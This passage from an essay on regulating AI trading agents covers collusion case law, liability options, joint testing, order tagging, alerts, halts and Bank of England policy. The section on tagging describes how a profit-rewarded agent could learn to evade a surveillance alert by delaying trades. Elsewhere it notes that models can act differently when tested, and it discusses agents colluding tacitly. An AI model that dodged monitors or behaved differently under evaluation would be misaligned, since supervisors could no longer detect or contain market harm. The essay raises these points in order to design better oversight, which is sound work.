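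*Sindell* makes a similar distinction in injury law. Sindell's lawyers argued that the drug companies had acted together because they relied on one another's tests and marketing methods. The Supreme Court of California answered that imitation is common in industry, and treating it as joint action could make any manufacturer liable for the defects of a whole industry's products. It distinguished an earlier case about exploding blasting caps, in which six manufacturers had left some of their safety work to a trade association. Four trading firms might look more like the blasting-cap makers if they let a common trade body decide how to test their agents, but not if they merely copied one another's methods.

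### When competitors use the same pricing software

Lawyers call some cartels "hub-and-spoke" because the competitors, or spokes, each deal separately with a hub, such as a supplier, and also have an agreement with one another. Pricing software has made it much easier for a company to become a hub, because many competitors can buy recommendations from the same vendor without speaking to each other.

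RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software based its recommendations partly on landlords' private data, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. It also contained rules, called guardrails, that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share this data and to use software they knew was designed to align their prices.

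In November 2025 RealPage and the government proposed a settlement. The Justice Department says the settlement would require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data, but only if it was at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. The company would also have to remove or redesign the features that aligned prices, and accept a monitor. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) notes that the settlement included no financial penalty. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

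A group of states argued that the federal deal with RealPage did not end their cases, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains a separate settlement that the government proposed in July 2026 with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee had approved the settlements in that case. These settlements show that using shared software can be expensive for customers as well as the vendor, but they do not establish which uses are illegal.

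In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests of Las Vegas hotels alleged that they had paid inflated prices for their rooms because competing hotels licensed the same pricing software, GuestRev. Its vendor, Cendyn, advertised that users accepted 90% of its recommendations. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over about a decade, and the guests had dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use it. The guests also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another.

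The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several hotels might learn from the same researcher that guests will pay to check out late, and all start charging for it, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The comparison is fair, but it would be less convincing if the software had learned that raising one client's price is safe because its other clients will raise theirs too. No ordinary researcher has that kind of influence over competing hotels. The guests had not alleged that the software learned this.

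The Ninth Circuit contrasted the hotels with an association of Plymouth car dealers, whose conviction it had upheld in 1960. The dealers had agreed on a list of starting prices and circulated it, although nobody had to follow it. The court also said its analysis might change if a vendor shared its clients' confidential information, and it did not decide whether a firm may let a vendor make binding pricing decisions for it.

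Not everyone accepts this reasoning. The American Antitrust Institute asked for a larger panel of judges to rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). US antitrust agencies had argued that competitors can break the law by accepting a vendor's invitation to act collectively, even without a direct agreement with each other (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal. Companies were facing dozens of similar cases (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026), so other courts may well disagree.

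California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the data can be public. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting its recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data.

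The bill may matter most at the start of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs now have to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the change as a lower pleading standard for the same prohibited conduct. That could help plaintiffs considerably in algorithm cases, because the evidence they need is often in a vendor's training data and settings, which they are unlikely to see unless the case survives until the court orders disclosure.

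### Four agents without a hub

The pricing software cases show that responsibility depends heavily on the connections between the firms, though the comparison is loose because those cases are about what sellers charge and the four trading firms were buying. If the firms had all licensed one vendor's agent, and the vendor had used each firm's planned purchases to advise the others, an investigator could look for a hub much like the one alleged in RealPage's case. If the vendor had sold them separate copies that saw only public prices, their situation would be closer to that of the Las Vegas hotels.

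In the original example, each firm trained its own agent. There is no vendor to question, no shared contract and no private data passing between the firms. AB 325 would not help either, because it does not restrict a company's own proprietary pricing tools, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. A settlement like RealPage's would also do little, because these agents react to public prices and cutting off confidential data would not stop them.

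Goldstein argues that this may require regulators to change how they approach collusion. Regulators have looked for communication or intent because they believed that people could hardly sustain collusion without it. In Goldstein's experiments, learning programs caused the same harm without communicating, so a regulator who waits for evidence of communication will miss it. Goldstein makes the same argument more strongly about coordinated manipulation, which can destabilise prices, but does not propose a specific rule.

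This argument is strongest if the law requires an agreement only as a way of detecting harmful coordination, because regulators should then replace the requirement when it stops working. But the requirement also tells firms how to stay within the law. A trader can obey an instruction not to discuss prices with competitors, but a firm would have much more trouble knowing whether it was complying with a rule that its agent must not end up coordinating with agents the firm has never seen.

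This objection is serious in the case of the four firms. Firm A could not see the other agents' plans. Even if it had guessed what was coming and withdrawn completely, the price would have risen 8%, and late buyers would have lost $8 million instead of $9 million. Punishing Firm A for the whole bubble would mean punishing it for something it could neither foresee nor prevent.

Regulators need not wait for direct evidence of intent before acting. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, proposes a harm-based definition of manipulation and several layers of liability. Regulators could use such a definition to order firms to change their agents or to recover money, while courts still required proof of intent for serious punishment. The objection about foresight is much weaker against an order to change an agent than against a prison sentence.

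The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes a related proposal by the law professor Tom C.W. Lin, who would increase penalties for AI-related misconduct according to a culpability score and reduce them for firms with good compliance programmes. This would work well if Firm A had ignored warnings and the others had tested carefully. If all four had been careful, their scores would be low, and the people who bought at the peak price would still have lost $9 million.

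### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it and can predict what it will do. The maker or operator of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behaviour, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold either responsible. The machine can't reasonably be blamed either. Society would then have to stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept harms that nobody is responsible for.

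The usual reply is that somebody always chose to deploy the machine. A person who releases a dog in a crowded park can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible for taking the risk. Jonathan Hall applies the same reasoning to trading, arguing that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is to blame for its unexpected behavior.

This is a convincing answer when one agent does the damage, as the corn program did, because the firm could have tested it, limited it or left it switched off. It is less convincing for the four firms, because each deployed an agent that would have moved the price by a harmless 1% on its own, and none of them chose the combination. One could reply that each firm knew it was entering a market full of other agents, and that published experiments have made bad interactions a known risk. A firm that never considered this risk may have been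 careless, but a firm can know that something might go wrong among thousands of agents without knowing what to do about it.

So a small gap in blame probably remains. It existed before computers, since crowds and committees can also do harm that no individual member could have prevented. But Matthias is too quick to infer a gap in liability from a gap in blame. Courts sometimes make people pay for harm without blaming them, and legislators could require the same for the losses in the four-firm example.

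### Recovering the money without blaming anyone

The mildest option is disgorgement, in which a firm gives up what it gained. Nobody has to divide the $9 million by cause, because each firm's profit is in its own accounts. If Firms A, B and C each made $700,000 from the bubble and Firm D, which sold too late, lost $100,000, disgorgement would recover $2.1 million. American regulators normally have to prove a violation to demand disgorgement, so legislators would have to create a no-fault version.

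Disgorgement would also leave most of the loss uncovered. Much of the lost money went to other people who happened to sell near the top, including some of the trend-followers. Firm D would pay nothing, despite having pushed the price as hard as the others. Disgorgement is also a poor deterrent, since a firm whose profitable bubbles are detected one time in four keeps three quarters of the profit on average.

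A compensation fund could pay victims even if the firms running the agents were bankrupt. Investigators would not first have to reconstruct every agent's reasoning or trace the harm to particular firms. If agents traded $20 billion of shares a year in a market, a levy of 4.5 cents per $100 traded would raise $9 million. But careful firms would subsidise careless ones unless the levy varied with each firm's record.

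The harder question for a compensation fund is whom to pay. Repaying everyone who bought before a fall would encourage people to chase rising prices. In the four-firm example, some of the people who lost money were trend-followers, whose buying accounted for five of the nine percentage points of the price rise. A pension fund that happened to buy that morning has a better claim, but using order records to tell the two apart could take almost as much work as finding a culprit.

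Strict liability with compulsory insurance would give firms more reason to reduce the danger. Each firm would pay its share of the harm however careful it had been, and the averaging method could determine the shares. If there were a 2% chance of such a bubble each year, a firm whose share was $2.25 million would have an expected annual bill of 0.02 × $2.25 million = $45,000, and its insurer would charge somewhat more. A firm could lower this cost by trading less or by using an agent that did not buy because prices were rising.

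In *Sindell*, the court made a similar argument about drug companies, quoting an earlier opinion that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost "among the public as a cost of doing business". The argument is weaker here because insurers have years of data on defective products and almost none on bubbles caused by interacting agents, so the 2% would be little more than a guess. The losses could also arrive all at once if many insured agents reacted to the same event. Market makers might respond to high premiums by quoting worse prices, passing the cost on to ordinary traders.

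Still, an insurer that covered all four firms could require details of each firm's agent and notice that the agents reacted to rising prices in much the same way. The firms can't notice this themselves because none of them can see the others' agents. The insurer would also have a strong financial reason to look, because it would have to pay the whole $9 million.

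## Oversight that does not depend on finding a culprit

Exchanges and regulators can do more than an insurer about the dangers of interacting agents, because they can demand data from every firm and halt trading. Some of their measures apply before an agent starts trading, and others apply while it trades or after something goes wrong.

### Testing agents together

In a joint test, testers put frozen copies of several firms' agents into one simulated market, along with programs that stand in for everyone else. They run the simulation many times, first with each agent alone and then with different groups, and compare the prices. In the four-firm example, this would reveal the 9% rise that no agent produces alone, and removing agents one at a time would show that it takes three to attract the trend-followers.

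Even a thorough test of each agent alone would miss this, because it cannot measure whether the agents act at the same time. Suppose four agents each buy the same share on a quarter of mornings. If they decide independently, three or more will buy on the same morning about 5% of the time, or 13 mornings in a year of 250 trading days. If they all react to the same news feed, all four will buy together on about 62 mornings. In both cases, testing a single agent would show only that it buys on a quarter of mornings.

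*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar structure. Groups of nine language-model agents chose between services with limited capacity, and each agent's prompt contained a random number. Agents in some groups all had the same number, and agents in other groups had different ones, but the full set of prompts across all groups was the same under both arrangements. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate under both arrangements, but the groups with a shared number made markedly worse use of the capacity.

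Central banks are starting to build simulated markets for this purpose. *Project Logos* (2026) announces a project by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will compare language-model portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. That could reveal the danger from 5,000 customers whose agents pick the same small company. It probably would not reveal spoofing, because it studies how managers divide money between investments, not how they place and cancel orders.

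Joint tests are expensive. Four agents can form 15 groups, but 20 agents can form more than a million, so testers could try only a sample. Firms would refuse to hand their agents to competitors, so an exchange or regulator would have to run the tests in a sealed facility and repeat them whenever a firm retrained its agent.

A badly designed test could create the collusion it is meant to detect. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to collude only after millions of periods together, and a joint test that left learning switched on would let rival firms' agents train together in the same way. Testers should destroy any copies that learn during the test and keep the results out of the firms' training data.

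Joint tests also share a weakness with single-agent tests, since some models act differently when tested, as Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra. Joint tests are therefore better at finding dangerous combinations than at proving a combination safe.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Agents can produce worse results together even when they are on the same side. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents used the same Claude model.

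One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating someone cost $4,000 and discharging them cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. That alone brings the average to

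(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other, and the teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at three points. A firm could not have predicted both results by testing the model alone, or by testing a team on only one of the jobs.

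Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's job. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The researchers also relied on another language model to label the agents' behaviour from the transcripts.

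Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's files, helped more than group chats and mutual reviews, which did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, having a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, compared with an ordinary team. Having the project manager write a safety document first raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

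A bank that runs several agents under one manager could copy this arrangement, though it would be wise to test it first because the study covered only Claude models and did not involve trading. Rival firms could not copy it. The agents in the study shared a goal and files, and their manager could appoint a lead, whereas Firm A's safety lead has no power over Firm B's agent and no right to see its plans. If the four firms gave one person access to all their plans, competition authorities might suspect a cartel.

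The agents in *Worse Together* (2026) were more like rival firms, because they served separate users with partly separate interests. Across four simulated environments, they often did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone. According to the paper, a team lead can help in a controlled setting, but a shared workspace may not have one. In a financial market, the exchange and the regulator are the obvious candidates for that role, since they can see orders from several firms and have some power over all of those firms.

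### Tagging orders and adding them up

A supervisor watching for joint effects during trading needs to know which agent placed each order. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, calls for "traceability" of customers' agents, meaning that firms can identify which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. An order could carry a tag with this information and the name of the underlying model. India already requires an identifier on retail customers' algorithmic orders.

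If every broker used the same tags, a supervisor could detect the combined buying of the 5,000 customers. The four firms are harder to spot because their agents have nothing in common except their behaviour. The supervisor might set an alert for when agents from three firms buy the same share within ten minutes and its price rises by 2%. That would catch the four firms, but only when the third one bought, and by then the trend-followers would already be joining in.

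Such an alert would also produce many false alarms, since agents often buy together because a company has announced good news. A market with 3,000 shares and 250 trading days has 750,000 chances a year for a false alarm. If ordinary news set off the alert on 0.5% of them, the supervisor would get 3,750 false alarms a year, or 15 every trading day. With ten real bubbles a year, about one alert in 376 would be real. Software could dismiss many of the false alarms by checking for news, but a bubble can also begin with real news.

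Tags can be wrong or incomplete. A firm might register one agent under ten names, or not know which model its supplier uses. Checking whether agents use the same model would also miss some joint failures. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report the view of members from finance, technology and universities that shared dependencies can make systems fail together even if their models differ.

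A learning agent might also learn to avoid the alert, even if nobody tells it that the alert exists. Suppose buying alongside other agents earns it $100, but four times in ten the alert brings a trading halt that costs it $150. On average it makes

0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $150 = $0

If the agent waits eleven minutes after the others have bought, it makes $70 without setting off the alert. An agent rewarded for profit will learn to wait. The delay helps if it lets the price settle, but if the trend-followers join in anyway, the agent has only moved the bubble outside the ten-minute window. The supervisor should count sudden price rises and reversals as well as alerts. If the alerts become rarer but the reversals do not, the agents have probably learned to avoid the detector.

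Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that this problem could become general, because agents can learn how people think and respond while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He recommends that central banks adopt simpler and more robust rules. In market surveillance, that would favour basing alerts on harmful price movements rather than on complicated descriptions of suspicious orders, but such alerts would come only after some of the harm had happened.

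### Price limits and halts

A price limit blocks trades too far from a recent price. A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large move, and a market-wide halt stops all trading. An exchange can apply all three automatically, without knowing why the price moved. A 10% limit would have prevented anyone from buying Accenture shares for one cent during the 2010 flash crash.

In the four-firm example, pausing trading once the price had risen 5% would interrupt the bubble about halfway. If the price then fell straight back, late buyers would lose $5 million instead of $9 million. But a pause alone won't stop a trend-following agent, which will keep buying if it faces the same rising prices when trading resumes. A pause of several minutes could help by giving people time to discover that no news explains the rise and to offer shares for sale.

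Halts can only limit harm that involves a large price movement. The corn program's false offers move the price by a few cents at most, and programs that collude by trading cautiously may never trigger a circuit breaker.

A halt can also trap people who urgently need to sell. Suppose a fund must repay a $1 million loan by noon and the exchange halts trading in its main shareholding at eleven. The fund has to sell another share instead, which spreads the fall to that share. Other investors who see the price approaching the limit may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and so trigger the halt. Learning agents could quickly learn to do the same, because being stuck costs them money.

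If the halt covers only one exchange, the selling can move to another. Suppose buyers are bidding for 8,000 of a company's shares on a large exchange and 2,000 on a small one. The large exchange pauses, and within milliseconds an agent sends the small one its order to sell 5,000 shares. That order uses up every bid there, with 3,000 shares still to sell. To prevent this, a halt has to cover every exchange that trades the share, and preferably the related futures and options. That is difficult across national borders and even harder in crypto markets.

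Stopping only the AI agents would let people continue trading, but it could remove most of the buyers from a falling market. Shutting down whole systems can do damage outside the market too. Members of the Bank of England's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that also blocks payments across the financial system. They also worried that agents may act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers.

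Brunnermeier would prepare for such failures by dividing markets so that a market reserved for humans remains as a fallback. The fallback would work only if enough people regularly used it. If agents did nearly all the trading in normal times, the human market might be almost empty when it was needed.

### The Bank of England's position in 2026

The Bank of England takes these joint effects seriously but has been slow to commit to particular measures. In April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The letter cited the simulation work on herding and said the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

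In the Sintra speech in June, Breeden argued that authorities must now ask not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether the financial system as a whole can "observe and contain" what the models do. This was partly because of doubt that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Breeden suggested that the work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether to write public policy goals into agents' objectives, and whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The speech did not propose a rule on either.

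The Financial Policy Committee's November assessment says that agents acting as intended could still produce "destabilising collective outcomes", including through interactions between firms. The Committee wants the questions of accountability, liability and compensation raised by customers' agents settled "rapidly". It expects firms' internal controls to evolve and says that the adequacy of system-wide safeguards will need assessment. The assessment announces no tagging rule or special halt for AI agents.

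The committee still saw little use of agents in the most important financial functions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover financial services generally, so they do not show how many of these agents trade.

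The Bank's caution makes sense for halts, which can do harm if regulators design them badly. It is harder to justify for tags, because a supervisor can't reliably add them to old orders. If the first serious episode comes before the tagging rule, investigators won't have tags to work with.

### Keeping records and publishing findings

The first step after an episode is to preserve the evidence. Firms could save a copy of each agent at fixed intervals and another whenever an alert goes off. Simple programs need little storage. For example, the table behind one of Dou and colleagues' trading programs has 46,500 entries and takes up less space than a typical photograph. A large language model takes up far more, but its supplier could keep one copy of each version for all its customers.

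With these copies, investigators could replay the episode with a circuit breaker set at a different level. If the replay suggested that that level would have prevented the harm, a regulator could require it even if no firm had broken a rule.

When investigators publish their findings, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its July 2026 incident, other firms can check for the same weakness. In finance, manipulators could also learn a new technique from a full report, so investigators might give exchanges the details several months before publishing them.

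A bigger difficulty is that firms will say as little as possible if their statements can be used against them in court. Legislators could protect what firms tell the investigators, but this might deprive victims of evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect the firms' explanations and leave their order records and saved agents available to courts. Some firms would still stay silent, but the investigators would have copies of those records and agents.

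### A named person or a market-wide supervisor

Regulators could require each firm to name a person accountable for its agents, or they could have one supervisor watch the whole market. The accountable person and the supervisor would notice different failures.

| Failure | Named person in each firm | Market-wide supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that encourages misleading orders | Can see it before trading starts | Sees only the resulting orders |
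| One agent's large offers never trade | Can see it and switch the agent off | Can see it, but may not know the reason |
| Two agents in one firm trade with each other | Can see it | Can see it if the tags are accurate |
| Four firms' agents cause a bubble together | Sees one ordinary purchase | Can see it with data from every exchange |
| Agents at several firms collude by trading cautiously | Sees one cautious agent | May miss it without copies of the agents to test |

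The named person is the closest equivalent to the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. Appointing one should help with the same problem, because someone in the firm then has to check what its agents do as a whole. But even if all four firms appointed excellent people, each would still see only their own firm's purchase, which moved the price by 1%. The supervisor could see all four purchases but would know much less about why each agent bought, and could not retrain any of the agents.

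The supervisor would therefore be more useful if it could give instructions to the named people. Suppose it sends an alert after two of the four firms have bought, and the other two pause their agents. The price rises 2%, the trend-followers never join, and late buyers lose $2 million instead of $9 million. The supervisor would not have to tell any firm who the others were. But an alert after only two purchases would go off far more often, and firms would miss some good trades. In a fast market, the instruction would have to go straight to the firms' software, under limits that the named people had agreed in advance.

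It can also be unclear which supervisor is responsible. The 2010 crash began in futures, which one US regulator oversees, and spread to shares, which another oversees. If each assumes that the other is monitoring the connection between the two markets, neither may notice agents that trade in both. One of them therefore needs access to the other's data and explicit responsibility for monitoring that connection.
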